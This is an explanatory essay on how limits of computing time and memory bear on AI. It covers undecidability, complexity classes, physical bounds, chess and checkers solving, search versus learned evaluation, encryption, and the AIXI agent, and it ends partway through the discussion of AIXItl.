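# How limits on computing time and memory constrain what AI systems can do

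## Computable, tractable and affordable: the background

An AI system runs on a physical computer, which has a fixed amount of memory and a limited time before somebody needs the answer or stops paying for the electricity. The mathematical theory of computation started with machines that have neither limit, and in the 1930s logicians worked out which problems such machines can solve. From the 1960s, computer scientists studied how much time and memory the solvable problems require, which became the field of computational complexity. Writers on AI draw on both. Some infer what an AI could do from what an unlimited machine can do, while others cite problems that even an unlimited machine provably cannot solve to argue that certain guarantees about an AI are impossible. Either kind of argument applies to a particular system only if it still holds given that system's actual memory and running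 time.

A problem is *computable* (for yes-or-no questions, *decidable*) if some program always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. It is *tractable* if the time and memory needed grow slowly enough with the size of the problem that people can solve it in practice. It is *affordable* if a particular computer can solve the case somebody wants solved within a given deadline and budget, which no general theorem can settle. Almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, as Aaronson (2011) points out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, so the difficulty usually lies in the time and memory they need.

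### What a program can do with no limits

The standard model of an unlimited computer comes from Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has an unlimited tape made of cells, each holding one symbol, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed, finite table specifies either which symbol to write or whether to move one cell left or right, and which state to enter next.

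Since the table is finite, anyone can write it down as a string of symbols and put it on another machine's tape. Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description together with an input and carries out, step by step, what the described machine would do. Ordinary computers work the same way, with fixed hardware and programs stored as data. Computer scientists call a language or a machine *Turing-complete* if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* recounts that rival definitions of mechanical calculation from the same decade turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This is a main reason for believing Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can compute everything a mechanical procedure can.

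Some problems cannot be solved by any of these machines. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops.

The proof that no program solves this is short. Suppose somebody had written a checker H that takes any program and any input and always finishes with the correct verdict. Use H to write a new program g. When g receives the text of a program p, it asks H whether p halts on its own text, and then does the opposite: if H answers "halts", g goes into an endless loop, and if H answers "runs forever", g stops. Now run g on its own text. If H answers that g halts, g loops; if H answers that g loops, g halts. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such checker. (Turing's paper proved closely related results about what a machine ever prints. The name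 "halting problem" came later, from Martin Davis in the 1950s.)

This rules out only a single program that is right about *every* program. For any one program the answer is yes or no, and it may be easy to find. Automatic tools have proved that certain Windows device-driver routines always return. Engineers who write software that must meet hard deadlines often keep to restricted languages in which such proofs are routine.

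Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from halting to almost any question about a program's behaviour. It covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning its output for each input, not of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for all programs which ones have it. To prove this, assume that a program that loops on every input lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and pick some program q that has it. To find out whether p halts on x, build a program r that, whatever its own input, first runs p on x, discards the result, and then behaves like q. If p halts on x, r computes the same function as q and has the property. If p runs forever, r never outputs anything and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

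Rice's theorem does not apply to every property of a program. Whether a program has fewer than a thousand lines is a property of its text, which anyone can check. Whether it stops within a million steps on a given input is also decidable, by running it for that many steps. Some authors have used Rice's theorem to argue that nobody could verify the safety of a superintelligent AI. Both exceptions matter to that argument, because questions about real systems usually concern one program and come with a time limit.

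### How the cost grows

Complexity theory counts two resources. Time is the number of elementary steps and space is the number of memory cells the program uses. For a machine $M$ and inputs of size $n$, the usual measure is the worst case:

$$t_M(n) = \max\{\mathrm{time}_M(x) : |x| = n\}$$

Here $|x|$ is the length of the input as written down. This matters a lot for problems about numbers, because a short numeral can name an enormous number. Sixty binary digits, for example, are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two tasks that look alike. Euclid's method can check whether two numbers share a common factor using at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Factoring a number by trying every smaller number as a divisor takes a number of divisions proportional to the number itself, so each extra binary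 digit doubles the work.

The first cost is polynomial (at most some fixed power of $n$) and the cost of trial division is exponential. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the gap looks like this:

| Input size $n$ | Time for $n^2$ steps | Time for $2^n$ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 3.6 microseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |
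| 300 | 90 microseconds | $6 \times 10^{73}$ years |

In the right-hand column, a computer a thousand times faster can only handle an $n$ about ten larger. By convention, then, theorists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. This definition also hardly depends on the details of the machine. A Turing machine has to move along its tape step by step, while a modern processor can go straight to any memory cell. But the Turing machine can simulate the processor with at most a cubic slowdown, so a problem the processor solves in polynomial time also takes the Turing machine polynomial time, because the cube of a polynomial is a polynomial.

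Three classes of problems come up often. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku, in polynomial time, whether or not anyone knows how to find one quickly. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field believes the three classes are different, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

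Kurt Gödel's 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson retells, illustrates all this. Church and Turing had proved that no program can tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof in a given formal system. Gödel asked instead whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. That is decidable, since a program can check every string of that length. With two symbols and $n = 1000$ there are $2^{1000}$ strings, and the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer has checked them all. But, as Gödel noted, it is far from obvious that no much faster method exists. If some method needed only about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, a machine could take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, and the undecidability of the original problem would make no practical difference. If the number of steps can be any fixed power of $n$, Gödel's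 question becomes whether P equals NP, which is still open.

The time hierarchy theorem, proved by Hartmanis and Stearns in 1965, shows that more problems can be solved when more time is allowed. For reasonable time bounds, if $t_2$ grows faster than $t_1 \log t_1$, then some problem is solvable within $t_2(n)$ steps but not within $t_1(n)$. The proof adds a time limit to the argument used for the halting problem. It constructs a machine D that reads the description of a machine M, runs M on that same description for up to $t_2(n)$ steps, and gives the opposite of M's answer. The logarithm covers the overhead of the simulation. D stays within the larger bound, and its answer differs on at least one input from that of every machine that stays within the smaller one. So $n^3$ steps are enough for some problems that no program can solve in $n^2$ steps, exponential time is enough for some that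 no program can solve in polynomial time, and for any time limit there are problems that need a larger one. However, D's problem is artificial. Factoring and most other problems that people care about are considered hard because nobody has found a fast method, and no comparable proof exists for them.

All these results concern exact answers, on the worst input of each size, as the size grows without end. The conclusions can change if any of these conditions is dropped. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for the variables of a logical formula that make it true. It is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Yet programs quickly solve SAT for large families of formulas that arise in practice. For some other NP-complete problems, a fast method gets provably close to the best answer. For example, the smallest set of points that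 touches every link in a network is hard to find, but a simple procedure finds a set at most twice that size. Polynomial time is also only a rough stand-in for feasibility, since an algorithm that takes $2^{1000} \cdot n$ steps runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to finish in practice.

Hardness can extend beyond a few unusual inputs, however. Modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard on average, and Aaronson reports that almost all complexity theorists believe such problems exist in NP. Some lower bounds also apply to inputs of a fixed, modest size. Lipton and Regan (2015), in *Transcomputational Problems*, cite a theorem of Larry Stockmeyer about logical formulas short enough to fit into eight lines of 80 characters. Any circuit that decides all the formulas of a certain class up to that length needs more gates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even so,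 they add, a small program might solve every formula of that kind that anyone ever writes down.

### A machine with finite memory

Real computers have finite memory. Suppose a machine has $m$ bits in total, counting everything that can change: registers, working memory and disk. Its configuration at any moment is then one of $2^m$ patterns. If it runs without outside input or randomness, each configuration determines the next. After $2^m$ steps, it has either halted or repeated a configuration, in which case it will loop forever. Running it for $2^m$ steps therefore settles whether it halts, so the halting problem is decidable for machines of this kind, which are called *finite automata*. A commenter called β-redex gives this proof in the discussion under Noosphere89 (2025), *Can a finite physical device be Turing equivalent?*

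Strictly speaking, then, the undecidability theorems do not apply to any physical computer. How much comfort is that? One megabit of memory, an eighth of a megabyte, gives

$$2^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{301{,}030}$$

configurations. The test needs hardly any extra memory, only a counter of about $m$ bits, but the number of steps is absurd. Marvin Minsky worked the same example in 1967 and warned against resting much on arguments from finiteness alone.

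Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than $2 \times 10^{47}$ bits per second per gram of its mass. He reasoned that a mass $m$ contains at most the energy $mc^2$, and that by the uncertainty principle a measurement lasting a time $\Delta t$ cannot distinguish energies closer together than about $h/\Delta t$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. Together, these limits allow roughly $mc^2/h$ distinguishable bits per second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth, running for the age of the Earth, could process about $10^{93}$ bits.

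The one-megabit machine has more configurations than that by a factor of $10^{300{,}937}$. Even 309 bits of memory, less than 39 bytes, give more than $10^{93}$ configurations. Stepping through the configurations is therefore infeasible for any real computer, and a safety argument gains very little from the fact that the halting problem is decidable for finite machines. It gains more from a program's structure. For example, we can prove that a particular loop stops by showing that it counts down to zero, without stepping through any configurations. Lipton and Regan similarly argue that Bremermann's figure limits brute force rather than problem solving in general. The obstacle may disappear if we change the algorithm, accept an approximate answer or use some special feature of the problem. They repeat Steve Wozniak's story about his first program, which was to find a route for a knight over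 all the squares of a chessboard. Before running it, he calculated that his brute-force version would take about $10^{25}$ years.

Noosphere89 argues that it makes sense to call a laptop Turing-complete, because the same code keeps working on larger inputs as long as somebody keeps adding memory. With enough memory, a short program can count to any number, whereas a finite automaton needs a bigger table for each new maximum. Another commenter, jbash, replies that nobody can keep adding memory, because every real machine has a limit. A program for the 6502, a 1970s processor, cannot use more than 64 kilobytes. The two are largely talking about different things. Turing-completeness is a useful property of a programming language or a design, because it means that the program does not have to change when the problem grows. But knowing that a design is Turing-complete does not help predict what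 a device with fixed memory can do on a problem that needs more.

Bremermann's limit is also far from anything that constrains engineers. So is the other famous physical bound, Landauer's principle, which states that erasing one bit of information releases at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature. At room temperature that is about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. (Computation that erases nothing escapes this bound, at least in theory.) Nvidia's H100, a chip that many AI companies have used, draws roughly 700 watts and performs roughly $10^{15}$ arithmetic operations a second, so it uses about $7 \times 10^{-13}$ joules for each operation. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, that would be over 200,000 times the Landauer minimum. On the same assumption, the chip would fall short of Bremermann's rate by a factor of about $10^{29}$ even if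 it weighed only a gram. In practice, engineers are limited by how much memory the machine has, how fast data moves in and out of it, what the electricity costs, and how long the user will wait.

### Time and memory in a language model

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, each roughly a short word or part of one. Most of today's language models are *transformers*, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*. Each layer uses *weights*, which are numbers set during training, to combine information from different positions in the text and then transform the list at each position. One run of the input through all the layers is called a *forward pass*, and it produces one next token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model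 again.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so each forward pass involves the same number of successive layer computations whether the question is trivial or very hard. To take more steps on a problem, the model has to produce more tokens. A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer, and each of those tokens requires another forward pass.

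Memory has two limits. The *context window* is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in one forward pass. *Number precision* is the number of bits the hardware uses for each number inside the network. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, and many systems use fewer bits to save memory.

*Inference compute* is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, ignoring the extra work that long texts require. By this rule, a model with 100 billion weights needs $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations to produce a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens. The chip described above would take about two seconds to do this at full speed, but it would run slower in practice.

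The finite-automaton argument also applies to transformers. Suppose the weights, precision and context window are fixed, the model always chooses its most probable token, the software drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, and there is no outside input. Once the window has filled up, the text in it determines everything that follows, so the model must eventually repeat itself. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible windows, so this guarantee has no practical use, as with the one-megabit machine. But it does mean that any proof that transformers are Turing-complete has to let something grow with the problem, such as the precision, the window or a memory outside the model.

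## Chess: solvable in principle, played well without being solved

A short program could play perfect chess, but nobody has a computer that could finish running it. Ordinary programs still beat every human player, so the amount of computation an exact solution requires can be a poor guide to what a machine can achieve.

### Working backward from the end

The rules of chess let a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. If players always do so, every game ends, because the number of possible captures and pawn moves is limited. Chess also has no dice and no hidden information. Every position therefore has a definite value: White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw.

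*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes how to find the result of chess under perfect play. The procedure, called *backward induction*, lists every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, and labels each final position as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. It then works back one move at a time, labelling each earlier position from the positions that can follow it. If it is White's turn and some move leads to a White win, the position is a White win. If every move leads to a Black win, it is a Black win. Otherwise it is a draw. The same rule applies to Black with the colours swapped. This eventually labels the starting position, and a perfect player always moves to the position with the best label.

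A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly $10^3$ possibilities. For a game of 40 moves by each side, Shannon estimated $10^{120}$ variations. He wrote that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. His figure was very cautious, since checking $10^{120}$ variations at that rate would take about $3 \times 10^{106}$ years.

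However, many different orders of moves lead to the same position, so labeling positions takes much less computation than following variations. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimated the number of positions by random sampling. He constructed a numbered set of $8.7 \times 10^{45}$ arrangements that includes every legal position, and drew two million of them at random. With other people's help, he determined whether a real game could reach each one, either by finding such a game or by proving that none exists. About 5.5% were reachable, which gives $4.8 \times 10^{44}$ legal positions with an error of less than 1%.

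For endings with few pieces, chess programmers have computed the labels by working backward from checkmate. The complete tables for seven pieces, kings included, cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes. Bojun Guo generated them in five months on two machines, according to revoof's announcement on the chess site Lichess, *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. With eight pieces there are about 90 times as many positions. *Op1*, a February 2026 Lichess post, presents tables for 1.3% of them, which take up 63 tebibytes, and says the full set is "not on the horizon".

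A table for the whole game, which starts with 32 pieces, would need $2 \times 10^{43}$ bytes at the density of the seven-piece tables, about 0.35 bits per position. Even at one bit per silicon atom, it would weigh about $8 \times 10^{18}$ kilograms, a ten-thousandth of the mass of the Moon. Its size in bits is far below Bremermann's bound of $10^{93}$ bits for a computer with the mass of the Earth, so the known laws of physics may well permit such a table, but it is far beyond anything people can build.

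### What it took to solve checkers

A perfect player does not need a full table. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solution. A game is *strongly solved* if people know the value of every position, *weakly solved* if they know the result and a strategy that achieves it from the start, and *ultra-weakly solved* if they know only the result. Sometimes the result can be proved without any search. Shannon proved in a few lines that White could at least draw a version of chess that allowed players to pass. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. The proof does not identify White's winning move, if there is one.

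The checkers team weakly solved the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Checkers has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, roughly the square root of the number for chess. One program worked backward from the end of the game until it had the value of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all, and compressed the results into 237 gigabytes. Another searched forward from the opening until every line needed for the proof reached a position in this database. The forward search took about $10^{14}$ steps, so the team never had to examine most of the game's positions.

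Schaeffer and colleagues took 18 years, with interruptions, to solve checkers. They began computing in 1989 and were using more than 200 processors at once at the peak in 1992. By 1996 they had the database for eight pieces, judged the rest too hard, and stopped. When they started again in 2001, new computers reproduced those seven years of work in a month. Their playing program, Chinook, was already stronger than any human by 1996, eleven years before they solved the game. They expected chess to stay unsolved for a long time unless somebody invented new technology.

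### Searching part of the tree

Shannon proposed that a program should look only a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning. His *evaluation function* gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and made small adjustments for weak pawns and for the number of available moves:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,\Delta W + 0.1\,\Delta M + \ldots$$

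Each $\Delta$ is White's count minus Black's. The letters $K$, $Q$, $R$, $B$, $N$ and $P$ stand for the pieces ($N$ is the knight), $W$ for pawn weaknesses and $M$ for legal moves. The large value for the king represents checkmate. The estimate makes sense only when no captures or other forcing moves are pending. Halfway through an exchange of queens, for example, one side appears to be a queen ahead.

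The program then does backward induction on these estimates, assuming that White picks the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. This is *minimax* search. In the example below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. (The individual scores are invented, but Black's best replies give the same three values as in Shannon's own diagram.)

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score if Black replies best |
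|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +5 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +3 | −6 |

Minimax scores all nine positions and chooses A. *Alpha-beta* search gets the same answer with less work. The first row shows that A guarantees White +1. The first reply to B scores −7, and Black can choose it, so B is worth at most −7 to White. That is already worse than A, so the program skips the other replies to B. It drops C after one reply for the same reason, and so scores five positions instead of nine. If it had looked at the replies to B from right to left, it would have scored all three before finding the one that rules B out.

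In a deeper search, the program keeps two numbers as it goes down the tree. Alpha is the score White can already force elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. Once the program can prove that a position's value falls outside this range, it stops searching that position.

With ideal ordering, where the program always tries the best move first, we can work out how much this saves. Take 35 moves per position and a depth of ten half-moves, five by each side. Minimax has to score

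$$35^{10} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{15}$$

positions. To prove that White can get at least some score, it is enough to consider one good move at each of White's turns and all 35 replies at each of Black's, which makes $35^5$ final positions. Proving that Black can hold White to that score takes another $35^5$. The two sets have one position in common, the one where both sides play their best moves, so the total is

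$$2 \times 35^5 - 1 \approx 1.05 \times 10^8$$

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, used alpha-beta search and is usually said to have examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed, the full minimax search would take 160 days, and alpha-beta with ideal ordering would take half a second. No program has ideal ordering, which would require knowing the best moves beforehand, but programs get fairly close by trying captures early and reusing the best moves from a shallower search.

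Chess remains infeasible to solve even with alpha-beta. At best, alpha-beta would reduce Shannon's $10^{120}$ variations to about $10^{60}$, and Deep Blue would need over $10^{44}$ years to search those. The half-second search is possible because it stops after ten half-moves and relies on an estimate.

### Better estimates in place of more search

If the search ends with an estimate, a better estimate should allow a smaller search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network that estimates the result from a position and suggests promising moves. *Monte Carlo tree search* then mostly examines those moves. The network learned only from games the program played against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional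 program, in a match while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Deep Blue had examined about 2,500 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero.

AlphaZero looked at fewer positions per second but did much more work on each, so positions per second doesn't measure total computation. One evaluation by a network of its size takes a few billion arithmetic operations, far more than adding up the values of the pieces. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta, now combined with a small, very fast neural network. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites *Elo* ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source descendant of AlphaZero. A lead of 400 Elo points means that the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

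Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, went further and removed the search altogether. They trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the winning chances that Stockfish assigns to a move in a given position. To play, their program runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest prediction. It never looks at the opponent's replies. They also entered it in a tournament against other programs, some of which played both with and without search:

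| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 270 million weights | 2299 | – |
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | – | 2935 |

(For AlphaZero and Leela, the figures without search use only the network's estimate of the result, and those with search allow 400 steps of tree search per move.)

In fast games on Lichess, the transformer reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have simply memorised them. But search still adds a lot. It raised the ratings of both AlphaZero and Leela by more than 400 points, and Stockfish is rated 636 points above the transformer, which means Stockfish should score about 97% against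 it.

The transformer's skill also came from search that was done in advance. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on each of 15.3 billion position-and-move pairs, which adds up to 8,864 days of computing on a single processor. Training compressed the results into weights that the program reuses in every later game.

### An exchange rate between training and play

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much search training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones chose Hex because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. Using his own version of AlphaZero, he trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and had the snapshots play each other. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards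 up to 9 × 9, as an absolute standard.

He then varied the size of the search during play on the 9 × 9 board, from one position to 512. With each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could keep the same strength using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. The search can't shrink below one position, because the network has to run at least once.

Jones was surprised that computation during training and computation during play could so easily replace each other, because he had thought of play as needing much less computation. On reflection, he attributed the difference to search having to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play everywhere. But training happens only once. Multiplying the training computation by ten adds nine times the original amount up front and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the computation on every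 later move. The extra training is worthwhile if the program will play millions of games, but not if it will play only a few. Developers of language models face a similar choice when they decide how many tokens a model may use on a task.

He also found that strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training computation, until play became perfect. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by only seven, even though going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells and so multiplies the number of ways to fill the board with black stones, white stones and gaps by $3^{17}$, or about 130 million. Play counted as perfect if the networks matched MoHex; nobody proved their moves correct. These results come from one game on small boards. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros later found similar gains from training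 in Connect Four and Pentago, which supports the relation between training and strength, but not the rate at which training can be traded for search.

### What a bound on perfect play leaves open

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them researchers at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that an artificial superintelligence will not be able to play provably perfect chess. They define artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. They add that this limit may not matter much, because heuristics give very strong play using a tiny fraction of the computing resources.

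They list other limits that would bind a superintelligence, including Landauer's principle, Bremermann's limit, the halting problem, the speed of light, the time that experiments on living things take, and the finite precision of measurements. They accept all of these but can't easily derive from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain. Most hardness theorems concern only exact answers in the worst case, so ruling out a useful capability would also take a proof that good approximate solutions are hard to find. They think current theory offers far fewer proofs of this kind. They suspect that for many problems the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find one and run it.

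I think this is basically right, but two of the claims need qualifying.

Checkers has $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions, but the team that solved it needed only about $10^{14}$ steps. Nobody has proved that chess on the ordinary board lacks a similar shortcut, so Genewein and colleagues' claim that perfect chess requires an exhaustive search of the game tree has not been proved. Theorists do know that some other problems are hard to approximate. One is satisfying as many clauses as possible in a logical formula where each clause has three different variables. Setting the variables at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even for formulas where all the clauses can be satisfied.

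Strong play on average also gives no guarantee about a particular position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela, in a lost position against Stockfish, set up a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the opponent cannot break. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and scored its advantage at +7, when +3 already corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. Its score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves, but the game was a draw. A good heuristic is therefore less useful than one would expect from its rating when every answer must be right, for instance because an opponent will look for the exceptions.

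### Encryption, where a near miss is worth nothing

Breaking a well-designed cipher is the standard example of a problem where approximation has not worked. AES, a cipher that protects much of the world's internet traffic, can use a 128-bit key. An attacker who has some text in both plain and encrypted form and wants the key faces $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possibilities. A billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need over ten trillion years to try them all. The best published attack on the full cipher that works for any key improves on this by less than a factor of four.

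Chess has about a million times as many legal positions as AES has 128-bit keys, so the size of the search space can't explain why programs can play chess well but can't find an AES key by searching. The difference is that chess has a useful evaluation function. A player who is a rook ahead will usually win, so a program can tell good positions from bad ones long before the end of the game, and a neural network can learn to do it better. An AES key with a single wrong bit produces output that looks as random as that of any other wrong key, so a search program can't tell when it is close, and a network has nothing to learn from.

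Nobody has proved that AES has no fast attack, but cryptographers trust it because many capable people have tried to break it and failed. RSA has held up less well, because it depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers and mathematicians have found factoring methods far faster than trial division. This is one reason RSA keys are now thousands of bits long. A large enough quantum computer would factor the numbers RSA uses in polynomial time. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT takes exponential time in the worst case even with three variables per clause. Even a correct refutation would not by itself break AES, because a method can take less than exponential time and still be far too slow for a 128-bit key.

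The bound also covers only finding the key by computation. An attacker who wants to read a message can steal the key, trick its owner, or take over a computer that holds the text before encryption. Genewein and colleagues cite a case in which AI found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user gain higher privileges, and drafted patches for them. An attacker with enough control over a machine can copy the key from its memory, however long the key would take to guess.

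## AIXI: an optimal agent that cannot be run

AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, starts out not knowing how its surroundings work, learns from what it observes, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. It deals with problems like driving a car, which stays hard even with unlimited computing power because nobody can give the program a complete set of rules for traffic. Perfect chess would be easy with that much power, since the rules determine exactly what follows from each move. No computer can run AIXI, but writers on AI safety have used it as a model of a very intelligent system, so it matters which conclusions about it also hold for agents that people can build.

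### The formula

In Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent and an environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a number $r_k$, the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice in essentially this form, where $m$ is the number of further cycles it looks ahead:

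$$a_k^* = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_{k+m}}\sum_{o_{k+m} r_{k+m}}\big[r_k+\cdots+r_{k+m}\big]\sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{k+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{k+m}r_{k+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, and each program $q$ is a hypothesis about the environment. The program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. The last sum runs over all programs that reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then continue with one particular possible future. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 as a general method of prediction.

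The square bracket contains the total reward in that future. The alternating $\max$ and $\sum$ signs work like the backward induction used for chess, except that the agent averages over the environment's possible responses instead of assuming the worst one. The $\arg\max$ picks the action with the highest value.

Suppose AIXI has a single decision to make, whether to go left or right, and only two programs fit its history, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, while the longer one predicts 0 for left and 10 for right. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for left and 10/9 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though it assigns a probability of 8/9 to getting nothing. The result also shows which program was wrong. With a longer horizon,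 the formula includes any later reward gained from such information, so AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore.

### In what sense AIXI is optimal

By construction, no agent earns more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted as in the formula. Genewein and colleagues give this as the precise sense in which AIXI is optimal, so AIXI does not necessarily do best in every environment.

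The theorem about prediction is stronger. If the shortest program for the true environment has $K$ bits, the expected squared errors of AIXI's predictions add up to at most $K \ln 2$, however long it runs, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For a 1,000-bit environment, the total is at most 693. But the bound covers only predictions about the results of actions AIXI takes, and it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

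Hutter uses an example with two possible worlds to show why no similar theorem can hold for rewards. In one world, choosing 1 on the first move leads to heaven, with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, and choosing 0 leads to hell, with no reward ever again. In the other world, the outcomes are reversed. If an agent doesn't know which world it is in, whichever move it chooses will lead to hell in one of them, and it can't undo that choice.

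Hutter therefore stated AIXI's "universal optimality" as an expectation, and proved only that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*: no other policy (a rule for choosing actions) does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a very weak guarantee, because Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. They also showed that the choice of the machine $U$ can matter a great deal. With a bad choice, AIXI initially assigns such a high probability to losing all future reward if it deviates from some mediocre routine that it never tries anything else.

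### Why no computer can run it

Computing the last sum in the formula requires knowing which programs reproduce the history. Some programs run for a long time without printing the next symbol, and because of the halting problem, no general method can determine whether they ever will.

We can approximate the answer increasingly well by running all programs side by side and adding each one's weight once it has reproduced the history, but we never know when to stop. Suppose that going left looks best after a year of computing. A short program that has printed nothing so far may finish the next day, and its large weight may make going right better. Hutter notes that the computation eventually settles on the correct action, but extremely slowly and without any sign that it has done so.

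His computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program is a policy, not a model of the environment. It outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A bad program could get its action chosen by outputting a huge estimate, so AIXItl admits a program only if it has found a proof that the program never overestimates. Before its first action, AIXItl generates and checks every possible proof up to some length $l_P$.

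By these estimates, AIXItl is then at least as good as any program within the limits that has such a proof. A program that acts well but can't justify its estimates within the limits may be better than AIXItl.

There are about $2^l$ programs and each may take $t$ steps, so one decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. Take $l = 100$ and $t = 1{,}000$, on a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers:

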